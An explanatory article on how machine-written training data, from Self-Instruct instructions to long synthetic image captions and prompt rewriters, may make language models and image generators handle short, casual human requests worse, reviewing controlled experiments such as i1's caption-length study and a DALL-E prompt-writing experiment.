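# Models Trained on Machine-Written Text and How They Respond to Human Instructions

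## What machine-written training text is and how it could disadvantage human requests

A language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build one in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets slightly better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably follow requests. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, in which they train the model on pairs of requests and good responses, adjusting its parameters in the same way to make such responses more likely when it receives similar requests. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and each attempt is scored to determine which behaviour to strengthen. Image generators learn in a comparable way from pairs of captions and pictures.

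What a model treats as a normal request depends on its training examples. People used to write nearly all of these examples, but other models now write a large part of them, because paying people is slow and expensive and the web holds a limited amount of human text. Model-generated text that developers use to train or test a model is called synthetic, or machine-written, text. It tends to have its own register (the variety of language typical of a situation or kind of writer), with full sentences, explicit conditions and tidy formatting. People typing into a chat box often write very differently. A model trained on machine-written requests may therefore respond best to requests of that sort, and worse to the short, casual or odd ones that people send.

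### How machine-written requests get into training

Machine-written text enters the training data of image generators directly, through recaptioning. A picture on the web comes with whatever text its owner put next to it, such as "us at the lake". In recaptioning, a model that can describe images replaces that text with its own description, perhaps a whole paragraph on the people, the light and the far shore. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, learned mostly from long captions of this kind.

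The classic recipe for generating written instructions comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The team and their labmates started a pool with 175 tasks they wrote by hand. At each step, a program showed GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, as examples for writing new ones. The program kept a new instruction only if it did not overlap too much with any in the pool, and it discarded some for being too long or too short. GPT-3 also wrote the answers. This produced 52,445 instructions, which the team then used to tune GPT-3. In a sample of 200, an author judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but that the instruction, input and answer were all in order only 54% of the time. The instructions averaged 15.9 words, so machine-written instructions are not necessarily long.

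Since then the method has gone from a niche technique to a core component of training, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Developers also use it earlier, in pretraining, by having models rephrase web pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of doing this. They prompted a small model to turn a page into, for example, a list of frequently asked questions, a step-by-step tutorial or a mathematical word problem with its solution. They then trained new models on half rephrased and half original text. The best ordinary web collection averaged 13.77 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 14.45 for the question lists and 15.31 for the word problems. The practice works by that measure, but the benchmarks are mostly exam-style questions and reading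 exercises, so a gain on them is weak evidence of how a model will handle a half-typed message from a phone.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. The company that prepared the data generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, some of it in question-and-answer form. If all the synthetic tokens went into the mix, they would make up roughly 40% of it, a share inferred here from the two totals. Other developers also include text that looks like requests in pretraining. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding machine-derived task descriptions and summaries to raw code, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean firm SKT blended instruction-style data into the later stages of pretraining.

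The newest route, and probably the most important for this question, is the training of agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent needs a whole task to practise on. In an example from Van Duijn and colleagues, one model invents a user who asks about the weekend weather in Leiden, another plays the agent and calls a forecasting tool, and a checker keeps the episode only if its parts are consistent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, lists 85,267 agent tasks, of which 54,692 (64%) had synthesized prompts. DeepSeek extracted the other prompts from existing sources, and states that those for its search and coding tasks did not come from actual user interactions. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a fully automatic data pipeline for every training stage, and the research agents in *QUEST* (2026) learned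 from entirely synthetic tasks.

One of DeepSeek's synthesized prompts is a request for a three-day trip from Hangzhou. It runs to about 220 words and imitates a chatty person ("One more thing about the second day"), then sets out three hotel price bands, each with its own rules for restaurant ratings and, in the upper two, for the price of an attraction ticket. Few travellers write like that. DeepSeek wanted tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning but has little to do with how people ask for help. Some developers try to make synthesized tasks more like their users' requests. The pipeline in *SearchArt* (2026) includes a search agent deployed to users, filtering by humans and a step that generates "user-style" questions.

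Some machine-written text also gets into pretraining data without anyone planning it, because much of that data comes from crawls of the web. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. In a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. The figure was 35% among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that those pages are not a random subset of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, mostly false alarms. Few web pages are requests, but this text can make the machine register more common in pretraining. Em dashes,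 which models favour, became about twice as frequent on the web between 2023 and 2026.

### Why rare kinds of request could fare worse

Let $x$ stand for one particular request. Write $p_{\text{human}}(x)$ for how often people send it and $\text{error}(x)$ for the chance that the model's response fails. The average error that people experience is then

$$\sum_x p_{\text{human}}(x)\,\text{error}(x).$$

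Training reduces a similar sum, but with the frequencies of the training distribution in place of $p_{\text{human}}$. A request that is common among people but rare in training therefore has a large weight in the sum above and almost none in the sum that training reduces. $\text{error}(x)$ also tends to be high where the model has seen few examples like $x$.

A hypothetical example illustrates how large the disadvantage could be. Suppose a model fails on 10% of specification-like requests and 30% of casual ones. If casual requests make up 5% of its training data, its average error rate on that data is 11%, and the developer concludes that the model is good. If casual requests make up 80% of what people send, the same model fails on 26% of their requests.

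There is reason to think machine generation does leave some kinds of text underrepresented. Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, point out that a model sampled without a plan tends to produce clusters of typical cases and miss edge cases (a related finding is that repeated training on synthetic text loses the rare examples). Their remedy is to have a model plan the range of examples before writing any. For a set of stories about cats, it lists factors such as type of cat, story format and audience, divides each into finer and finer branches, and then samples from the branches. This helps with coverage, but if the model fails to propose a branch such as "message with no verb and two typos", the plan won't supply those examples, however much data comes out of the other branches.

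The disadvantage is not inevitable, because a model's error on a request does not depend only on near-copies of that request in the training data. Pretraining still includes a great deal of human writing, much of it informal. If a model has learned there that "need itinerary pls" and "Please create an itinerary" mean the same thing, what instruction tuning teaches it about the polished request carries over to the casual one. In the invented example, the failure rate on casual requests might then be 12% instead of 30%. The developer would see an average error of 10.1% and people would experience 11.6%, which is not much worse. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on how well models generalise across wording, which the formula does not measure.

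*Self-Instruct* contains evidence pointing both ways. Wang and colleagues wrote 252 new instructions for everyday uses such as email and programming, deliberately varied their style, and graded the responses by hand. GPT-3 tuned on its own machine-written instructions came within 5 percentage points of an OpenAI model trained with private user data and human annotations. It also clearly beat GPT-3 tuned on two public collections of human-written instructions. This seems to count against the worry, but those collections consist of academic language-processing tasks, so their subject matter may have been the handicap. The test instructions also came from researchers taking care to write good ones.

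The order reversed on one of the academic collections. GPT-3 tuned on that collection's own training tasks scored 49.5 on its test tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, against 39.9 for the version tuned on machine-written instructions. Wang and colleagues attributed the higher score to the similar style and formatting of the training and test instructions, which is the mechanism at issue here, but familiar kinds of task could also explain it. They also warned that their method might leave a model brittle on uncommon and creative instructions. GPT-3 is very weak by 2026 standards, and a stronger model may generalize much better from one wording to another.

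### Length, information and wording

Machine-written and human-written requests differ in several ways at once, and it is easy to blame one for the effect of another. Take the Hangzhou trip, cut down to what a person might type:

> trip from hangzhou, 3 days starting oct 1, keep it cheap, dont hit any city twice

That is sixteen words. Here are the same facts, again in sixteen words, in the machine register:

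> Create an inexpensive three-day itinerary departing Hangzhou on October 1, visiting no city more than once.

If a model plans a better trip from the polished sentence, that is a *wording gap*: information and length are equal, and only the phrasing has changed. Now pad the polished sentence without adding a fact:

> Could you help me plan a three-day trip departing from Hangzhou on October 1? Please keep the cost low and don't include any city more than once.

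A model trained only on requests of fifty words or more might do better with this than with either short version, simply because short inputs are unfamiliar to it. That is a *length mismatch*. It could run the other way as well, since a model trained on *Self-Instruct*'s sixteen-word instructions could stumble over a long email. Finally, go back to the casual message and change one phrase:

> trip from hangzhou, 3 days starting oct 1, hotels under 500, dont hit any city twice

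The message still has sixteen words and no apostrophe in "dont", but it now gives a price limit instead of saying "cheap". If the result improves, the difference is an *information gap*, and a human travel agent would also do better with the price limit. Changing the style of the training data would not tell a model what this traveller means by "cheap", so it would still have to guess or ask.

DeepSeek's 220-word prompt differs from a typical human message in all three respects, so a drop in performance between the two would not show which difference caused it.

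Training can still affect how a model deals with missing information. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, generated 112,686 office tasks across 612 occupations. In their procedure a test agent tries each task and reports anything missing that blocks completion, and another model then repairs the request or its files. In their running example, a sourcing task, the repair adds a freight charge of 0.15 dollars per carton that one supplier's figures had lacked. If the blockage remains after a set number of repairs, the task goes in the bin. This is good practice for their purpose, and one of the models they trained on the results rose from 879 to 1565 on a chess-style rating of professional work. It also means that training leaves out the underspecified request, the kind that omits something the agent needs and cannot find. An agent that has practised only on complete requests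 has had little occasion to learn when to stop and ask, which would make the information gap worse for people who write tersely. (That last step is an inference; Zeng and colleagues did not test it.)

### A test with four cells

Suppose a study does hold length and information equal and finds that a model performs better on machine-style wording. That still would not show that machine-written training data caused the gap. Clean, explicit sentences might be easier for any model, including one that had learned only from people. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train one model on human-written requests and another on machine-written requests, and test each on both kinds. With invented scores out of 100, the outcome might look like this:

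| | Tested on human-written requests | Tested on machine-written requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on human-written requests** | 70 | 74 |
| **Trained on machine-written requests** | 70 | 80 |

The model trained on human requests does 4 points better on the machine-written test, so 4 points of the advantage have nothing to do with machine-written training. The model trained on machine requests does 10 points better. The quantity of interest is how far the gap changes with the training source:

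$$(80 - 70) - (74 - 70) = 6.$$

If that difference is near zero, the training source does not explain the wording gap, however large the gap is. The scores on human requests also matter. In this table both models score 70 on them, so machine-written training has favoured machine-style requests without making the model worse at human ones. If the lower left cell were 64, the training would have made the model worse at human requests.

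The subtraction is meaningful only if the two training sets cover the same tasks in the same amounts, with answers of the same quality. Answer quality is hard to match. When Wang and colleagues kept their machine-written instructions and had a better model rewrite only the answers, the tuned GPT-3 improved by 10%, which is larger than many of the wording effects a study might look for.

Few studies fill all four cells, mainly because training two matched models costs far more than testing one finished model. *Self-Instruct* includes both kinds of training but only human-written tests, so it fills the left-hand column. More commonly, researchers give a commercial model the same task in two wordings, which fills a single row. Companies rarely disclose their training mix, so it may not be clear which row. A single row can show that a wording gap exists and how much it disadvantages people who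 use the less effective wording, but both rows are needed to trace the gap to the training data.

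## Image generators trained on long machine-written captions

Image generators are useful for studying a disadvantage of this kind because a research team can keep the same pictures, change the captions and train a modest-sized model several times. Doing this with language models is usually too expensive. The question also matters in practice because most image generators since DALL-E 3 have learned at least partly from machine-written captions.

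### DALL-E 3's captions

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), Betker, Goh and colleagues explained why OpenAI stopped relying on the text that accompanies pictures on the web. Much of that text does not describe the picture. A photo of a white bathtub came with "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk", and one of an iron lying on a quilt came with "is he finished...just about!". Even accurate captions tend to leave out details that seem obvious to a person, such as the sink in a kitchen or the colour and number of objects. Betker and colleagues suspected that these flaws in captions were why image generators often ignored parts of a detailed prompt.

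Their remedy was a captioner, a language model that receives a numerical summary of a picture and predicts a caption for it. They gave one version extra training on short captions, and it described the bathtub photo as "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". They trained another version to write long captions, and its 75-word caption for the same photo mentions three pendant lights, a potted plant and "a serene and relaxing ambiance". DALL-E 3 learned from a mixture of 95% machine captions and 5% original ones.

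Betker and colleagues warned that if every training caption begins with a space, the generator will not work properly on prompts that lack one. A captioner's output may have many similar patterns that are hard to spot, such as ending every caption with a full stop or starting every caption with "a", and the generator will learn them. They mixed in human captions partly to counteract this. They did not test the effect of any of these patterns separately, but DALL-E 3 did inherit some of the captioner's other weaknesses. For example, both were unreliable about where objects stood in relation to each other, which affected DALL-E 3's handling of phrases like "to the left of".

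"Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" compares three generators that differed only in their training captions. One was trained on web captions alone, one on 95% short machine-written captions, and one on 95% long machine-written captions. CLIP, a separate model, rated how well the generated pictures matched their prompts. Both generators trained on machine-written captions scored slightly higher than the first when the prompts were human-written captions, and much higher when the prompts were long machine-written ones. In a further comparison, a blend with 95% machine-written captions did better than blends with 90% or 80%, even though the test used human-written captions. The paper concludes that there is "no downside" to synthetic captions.

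That is evidence against the simple version of the worry, though CLIP's rating is a coarse measure of overall resemblance. It also seems to conflict with a later passage in the same paper. Betker and colleagues reason that a generator trained this way adapts to long captions and that generators do badly on inputs unlike their training data, so the model works best when given only highly descriptive prompts. Since people do not write such prompts, the researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, expand each prompt first.

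They measured the effect on Drawbench, a set of deliberately awkward prompts. A version of GPT-4 that can view images judged whether each picture matched the original short prompt, so the added details earned no credit. Expansion raised DALL-E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%, a gain of 10.6 percentage points. The older DALL-E 2 gained 3.4 points and a rival generator, Stable Diffusion XL, gained 4.2. This would be expected if training on long captions had made DALL-E 3 more dependent on long prompts. However, the three models differ in many other ways, and DALL-E 3 may simply have been better at using GPT-4's help, which included interpreting the prompts. For example, GPT-4 turned a prompt beginning "A smafml vessef epropoeilled on watvewr" into a correctly spelled description of a small vessel on a lake.

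### Varying only the length of the captions

A much cleaner experiment came from Princeton in June 2026. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe building an open image generator through more than 300 controlled experiments, one of which varied only the captions. They had Qwen3-VL, a model that can describe images, write two captions for each of 13.7 million pictures. They instructed it to describe the image in detail in one paragraph for the long caption and to use one short sentence for the other. They then trained generators on different mixtures of the two.

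The test was GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that checks whether an image has the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. A perfect score is 1. Each generator received every prompt as written, with its text repeated several times, and as a descriptive paragraph that a small language model expanded from it. The last column below is the score on the expanded prompts minus the score on the original short ones.

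| Long captions in training | Short prompt | Same prompt 12 times | Expanded prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Expanding the prompt adds 0.13 (from 0.47 to 0.60) when the generator was trained only on short captions, and 0.56 (from 0.17 to 0.73) when it was trained only on long ones. The four-cell test subtracts the first gain from the second, which leaves 0.43 as the part of the gap that comes from the training captions. Most of that (0.30) comes from the generator getting worse at short prompts, and the remaining 0.13 comes from it getting better at expanded ones.

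The column of repeated prompts helps to explain why. Twelve copies of a prompt contain no more information than one, yet they lift the generator trained on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49. That is 0.32 out of a gap of 0.56, or 57%. Four copies already get it to 0.48. A large part of the problem therefore seems to be a plain length mismatch. The mismatch works in the other direction too. The generator trained only on short captions drops from 0.47 to 0.34 with twelve copies and to 0.24 with twenty. (Four copies actually help it, to 0.55, possibly because GenEval's prompts are shorter than even a one-sentence caption.)

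That leaves a difference of 0.24 between the repeated prompt and the expanded one. Some of this may come from the awkwardness of repeated text, and some from the details that the language model adds. Those details can have little to do with what the user wants. For the finished i1 model, Zeng and colleagues wrote a longer set of rewriting instructions, which includes the sample input "Four zebras." The sample output places the zebras side by side with clear space between them, so that their bodies and legs do not fuse. Someone who wants a picture of four zebras would not think to ask for this spacing, which helps the image generator produce zebras that can be counted.

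Qwen3-VL wrote both the long and the short captions, so the rows of the table differ in caption length and detail, not in whether a machine wrote the captions. A generator trained only on paragraphs written by people might fail just as badly on short prompts, but this experiment doesn't test that. GenEval's benchmark prompts also lack the slang and typing errors of real messages, so the 0.17 does not measure how the generator handles those.

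Zeng and colleagues ran this experiment on a single image collection, with models of at most about 3 billion parameters. They also cite research suggesting that GenEval agrees poorly with human judgement. These limitations seem unlikely to account for a drop from 0.47 to 0.17, but differences of a few hundredths, like the rise from 0.35 to 0.37 in the middle of the table, probably mean nothing.

Expanded prompts hardly changed the scores of two generators from other developers, Lumina-Image 2.0 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On the PRISM benchmark, for instance, Lumina's score went from 63.5 to 63.1. But the prompts in these tests are already much longer than GenEval's (sample prompts from the other two benchmarks run to 77 and 170 words) and needed little expansion, so the results don't show that the problem is limited to i1.

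### Why a vague prompt can be harder than a detailed one

Length is probably only part of the reason a generator trained on detailed descriptions might struggle with general ones. *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2026) proposes another reason and illustrates it with toy models whose "pictures" are points on a plane. The points form four clusters, standing for white dogs, black dogs, white cats and black cats. One model learned from the four specific labels and was then asked for a "cat". Another learned only from the general labels "dog", "cat", "white" and "black", and was asked for a "black dog".

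Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and improve it in many small steps. What such a model learns is the direction of each step, written $s(x \mid c)$ for an unfinished picture $x$ and a prompt $c$. Suppose it knows the directions for "white cat" and "black cat". If the two are equally common, the correct direction for "cat" is

$$s(x \mid \text{cat}) = w\,s(x \mid \text{white cat}) + (1-w)\,s(x \mid \text{black cat}),$$

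$$w = \frac{p(x \mid \text{white cat})}{p(x \mid \text{white cat}) + p(x \mid \text{black cat})}.$$

The weight $w$ depends on the unfinished picture. When the picture already resembles a white cat, $w$ is close to 1 and the process should finish the white cat. But a diffusion model learns only directions, not the probabilities $p$ needed to compute $w$. If it adds the two directions without proper weights, it moves toward a point midway between the clusters, where the training data had no cats.

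Going from general to specific is easier, because the directions can simply be combined:

$$s(x \mid \text{black dog}) \approx s(x) + [s(x \mid \text{black}) - s(x)] + [s(x \mid \text{dog}) - s(x)].$$

Here $s(x)$ is the direction with no prompt at all, and the formula contains nothing that the model has not learned.

The results of the toy experiment fit this only when the generator used guidance, a technique that exaggerates the influence of the prompt. Developers usually run image generators with it. With a guidance setting of 3, the "cat" samples were very far from the real cats (a divergence of 23.78, where 0 is a perfect match), while the "black dog" samples were close to the real black dogs (0.93). With a setting of 1, which means no guidance, the divergences were 1.20 and 1.51, and the asymmetry was gone. Zeng and colleagues used a setting of 12, so the effect may well have influenced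 their generators.

The toy models, with their four clusters of points, are far simpler than a real image generator. They learned their tiny vocabulary from nothing, whereas a real generator reads its prompt through a language model that has already seen the word "cat" in many contexts, which could supply some of what is missing. The argument is still useful because it concerns how specific a prompt is, so changing "cat" to "black cat" would fix the problem but repeating "cat" twelve times would not.

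### Training on long captions or on varied ones

Based on their table, Zeng and colleagues advise training only on long captions and having a language model expand the prompts people type, even short ones. A year earlier, in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) had instead advised varying caption length at random.

The researchers continued training an early public version of Stable Diffusion on a million pictures. Every model was trained on the same pictures in the same order, so only the captions differed. For testing, they took over 1,000 very short prompts from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o write three progressively longer versions of each. Every trained model produced ten pictures per prompt. Automatic raters scored how well the pictures fitted the prompt and how attractive they were, and a third measure captured how much pictures from the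 same short prompt differed from one another.

Long captions from the best captioner made pictures fit the prompt better at every prompt length, including the shortest. With weaker captioners, long captions left the model worse at the shortest prompts than it had been before the extra training. But even the model trained on the best long captions tended to respond to very short prompts with bland pictures and generic grey backgrounds, and ten pictures from one prompt looked much alike. Brack and colleagues suggest that a model trained on captions that mention everything fills in whatever a short prompt leaves open with the most generic choice. Random-length captions gave the best fit to prompts of any version they tried, and recovered much of the lost attractiveness and some of the lost variety.

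Short prompts held up much better here than in the i1 experiment, most likely because Stable Diffusion had already learned from ordinary web captions before the extra training began, so short text wasn't entirely new to it. Its captions also had to fit within 77 tokens, which limited the length of even the long ones. A rater that estimates which picture people would like is also a more lenient test than a benchmark that counts the objects.

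Varying the style of the captions had a different effect from varying their length. Brack and colleagues also had the captioner write as one of 20 characters, such as a photographer who attends to lighting and a biologist who attends to species. The captions varied strongly in style, but the model trained on them became drastically worse at following prompts. This suggests that telling a model to impersonate different people is a poor substitute for captions by different people. It doesn't show that varied wording is itself harmful, since a photographer and a biologist also describe different things.

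The two pieces of advice conflict less than they appear to, because they are for different products. Zeng and colleagues want the highest score from a generator with a language model in front of it. That generator never receives a short prompt, so its score of 0.17 on short prompts doesn't matter. Brack and colleagues want a generator that can handle any kind of prompt, and they count dull or repetitive pictures as failures, which GenEval does not. Brack and colleagues' advice is clearly better for someone who downloads a generator and types into it directly.

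The i1 table gives little support for using long captions alone. Expanded prompts score 0.73 whether long captions make up 60%, 80% or 100% of training, but at 60%, short prompts score 0.37 instead of 0.17. On this evidence, a developer could keep a good share of short captions without lowering the score on expanded prompts, and the model would fail less badly when the expansion step is missing. Long captions might still have advantages on other benchmarks, but the table has only GenEval scores.

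Expansion can reduce blandness. In tests on image generators, Zhang and colleagues had a language model expand the same short prompt differently for each picture. Of the techniques they compared, this produced the most varied and most attractive pictures, and it could exceed real photographs on both counts. However, the pictures also looked less like real photographs, and the variety came from details that the language model chose and the user had never mentioned.

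Released generators seem to have the same trouble with bare prompts. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained image-recognition models on pictures from thirteen generators dating from 2022 to 2025. When the prompt was only the name of an object class, newer generators produced pictures that were less useful for training. An object detector trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) reached an average precision of 11.9, compared with 3.1 for Qwen-Image (2025) and 20.2 for real photographs. In the related task of naming the object in a picture, using detailed captions as prompts restored some of the missing variety. Long training captions would produce this pattern, but so would developers' efforts to make pictures more attractive, and comparing finished generators cannot separate the two effects.

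### What human captions still contribute

Both sides of the dispute over length train on machine captions, so their results can't show whether it matters that a machine wrote them. The closest thing to a test of that is to compare short machine captions with human text from the web, which is also mostly short. Image generators do better with the machine captions. In the DALL-E 3 experiments, these gave slightly better scores even on human-written captions, and Brack and colleagues found that they improved prompt following. The two kinds of text also differ in accuracy, because much of the web text is irrelevant to its picture. But if machine wording itself harms a generator, the harm was too small to cancel out the benefit of accuracy.

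CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with texts and do not generate anything, also benefit from keeping some web text. *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* (Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on different kinds of caption and found that machine captions alone worked less well than a mixture of machine captions and web text.

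A likely reason is that a captioner has a narrower vocabulary, and mentions fewer distinct things, than all the people who write on the web. Brack and colleagues reproduce a training picture captioned "white-bellied-blue-flycatcher-female-2" on the web and "Bird on a ledge" in their captioner's short version. The web caption is barely English, but it identifies the bird. If that is the main difference, replacing web text removes knowledge from the training data, which is more serious than a change of phrasing and can't be repaired by rewording prompts. Betker and colleagues had a similar problem with DALL-E 3. Their captioner often invented species names for plants or left out those of birds, and they list a picture for the prompt "Arum dioscoridis", a flower, among the typical failures.

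## Software that rewrites people's prompts before the model sees them

Developers who train an image generator on long captions rarely expect people to write prompts that long, so they have a language model expand or rephrase each prompt first, as GPT-4 did for DALL-E 3. This can bring the prompt closer to the training captions in length and wording. But the language model sees only the prompt, so it has to guess any information the person left out.

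### How a rewriter works

The developer writes a fixed set of instructions for the language model. When someone submits a prompt, the software attaches it to those instructions, and the language model writes a new prompt. A text encoder then converts the new prompt, instead of the original, into the numbers that steer the image generator. The user may never see the new prompt.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (Boogu team, 2026), a report on an open image generator released in July, gives the example of a user who types only "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster". The rewritten prompt asks for an underlined title, a dark navy chalkboard background and three vertical sections, one for each law. It also asks for drawings of a book, a shopping cart and a rocket launch, labelled arrows for force and motion, a description in each section and an attribution at the bottom.

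Any good poster on the subject would need some of these details, such as the names of the three laws. The navy chalkboard is a choice that the original five-word prompt left open. The resulting poster is much more coherent than the one from the original prompt, but a teacher who had pictured something bright and simple would have to ask again.

Rewriters also do some of the reasoning that image generators do badly. They have to turn "Draw the result of 7 × 8" into a request for the number 56, and "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk" into a request for a platypus, which is partly a guess because an echidna also fits. For "five apples", the Boogu rewriter describes where each apple goes, because generators often miscount. It also removes content that breaks the developer's rules.

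How much a rewriter adds depends on its instructions. *PromptSMC* (2026), a method that uses reworded prompts to explore possible pictures, includes a "minimal" instruction to rephrase without adding details and an "extensive" one to make the prompt more detailed and descriptive. The Boogu team want a rewriter to be "a translator, not an enhancer", which leaves an already clear prompt essentially unchanged. Their argument that such a rewriter can only help depends on the language model always recognising a clear prompt, but a short prompt may be vague by accident or open on purpose, and the two can look identical. The team's preference test doesn't settle this, because a model imitating 27 kinds of user wrote the test prompts.

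### Whether one rewriter suits every generator

Developers caption their training pictures in different styles, and some tune their generators towards photographs while others favour illustration. The Boogu team conclude that a rewriter fitted to one generator's captions may give another generator unfamiliar input and make its pictures worse. They give no figures for this, but they show that a generator can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Adding the character for "and" to a Chinese prompt about a dragon and a phoenix broke up a familiar four-character idiom and changed the picture markedly, though the meaning stayed the same.

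Other researchers are more optimistic about general-purpose rewriters. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) describes a rewriter trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for 24 aspects of the match between picture and text, and presents it as suitable for any image generator. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) used the same rewriter with five generators, and the average score rose for all five. A general-purpose rewriter therefore seems to help more often than it harms. A rewriter fitted closely to one generator might help that generator more but suit others poorly.

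A test that gives two generators the same prompts may favour the one trained on captions that resemble those prompts, as the i1 experiment showed for caption length. The Boogu team therefore call many such comparisons unfair and recommend adapting the prompts to each model.

Testing a generator with its rewriter on is a reasonable way to compare finished products, but the score then partly measures the rewriter. It would also hide the disadvantage people face when no rewriter is available. If a generator does badly on prompts in people's own words because its training data included few of them, a test should reveal that weakness. Publishing scores with and without the rewriter would be more informative than choosing one.

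### What rewriting gains

Abdulrahman and colleagues separated prompts that need only more detail from prompts that require an inference. A request for a cherry tree in winter requires an inference. Given the plain prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew spring blossoms. The rewriter, a version of Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters, specified bare branches, light snow and no blossoms. Another model then checked each picture against a list of the prompt's requirements. The scores below are the average percentage of requirements met on eight benchmarks where prompts need only detail and five where they require an inference.

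| Generator | Detail, plain prompt | Detail, rewritten | Inference, plain prompt | Inference, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 69.3 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 50.8 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 85.3 | 87.6 | 47.4 | 61.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 76.9 | 86.2 | 42.0 | 61.6 |

The gains are large when the prompt requires an inference, and newer generators benefit at least as much as the older one. On detail prompts, the benefit depends on how much the prompt already contains. Stable Diffusion gained 3.5 points on GenEval's short prompts but only 0.4 on the long descriptions in both DPG-Bench and DOCCI, which is consistent with a length mismatch.

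Rewriting increased the time per picture by 64%, from 4.3 seconds to about 7. Smaller rewriters were faster but less useful. A version with 2 billion parameters added 1.8 points on the inference prompts, compared with 13.1 for the large one.

To avoid the delay, Abdulrahman and colleagues trained the text encoder to do part of the rewriter's job and left the image generator unchanged. At each step of producing a picture, they compared the directions in which the plain and rewritten prompts steered the generator, and adjusted the encoder to bring them closer. They also trained some unused positions after the prompt to carry the encoder's representations of words the rewriter would have added, such as "bare" and "snow-covered".

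With the new encoder, Stable Diffusion scored 72.4 on plain detail prompts, matching the rewriter. On inference prompts it scored 43.0, achieving 41% of the rewriter's gain. The detail-prompt result suggests that the generator could already draw what people were asking for, but that the encoder represented short requests poorly. Developers can apparently fix some of this problem in the model, without asking people to write differently.

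However, the checklists cover only what the prompt requires, so an unwanted navy background doesn't lower the score. A person who already has a picture in mind might judge the same additions quite differently.

### When people know exactly what they want

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested prompt rewriting. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The final sample was 1,893 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person wrote prompts to try to reproduce one of 15 target images, five each from business and marketing, graphic design, and architectural photography.

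The participants had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was in the top fifth. The researchers randomly gave each of them DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting the prompts. None of them knew which system they had or that software might change their words. The system had no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to work on its own.

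The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten pictures from it and using CLIP to measure how closely each resembled the target, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, a modest difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably descriptive rather than padding.

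The newer model could have produced the higher scores by itself, or people could have earned some of them by writing better prompts for it. To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues replayed the old prompts on the new model. Write $p_2$ for the prompts by people who had DALL-E 2, $p_3$ for those by people who had DALL-E 3, and $Q(m,p)$ for the average similarity when model $m$ draws prompts $p$. The total gain then splits into two parts:

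$$Q(3,p_3)-Q(2,p_2)=\underbrace{Q(3,p_2)-Q(2,p_2)}_{\text{better model}}+\underbrace{Q(3,p_3)-Q(3,p_2)}_{\text{changed prompts}}.$$

The first part came to 0.0084, or 51% of the gain, and the second to 0.0079, or 48%. (The researchers estimated each quantity separately, so the shares do not quite add up to 100%.)

The share of the gain attributed to the prompts depends on whether the prompts or the model is changed first. The researchers also gave the DALL-E 3 users' prompts to DALL-E 2, where they scored only 0.0020 higher than the prompts written for it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the prompts are changed first, they account for about 12% of the gain. The longer prompts helped mainly with the newer model. One plausible reason is that DALL-E 3 had learned from long captions, but it was also more capable in other ways.

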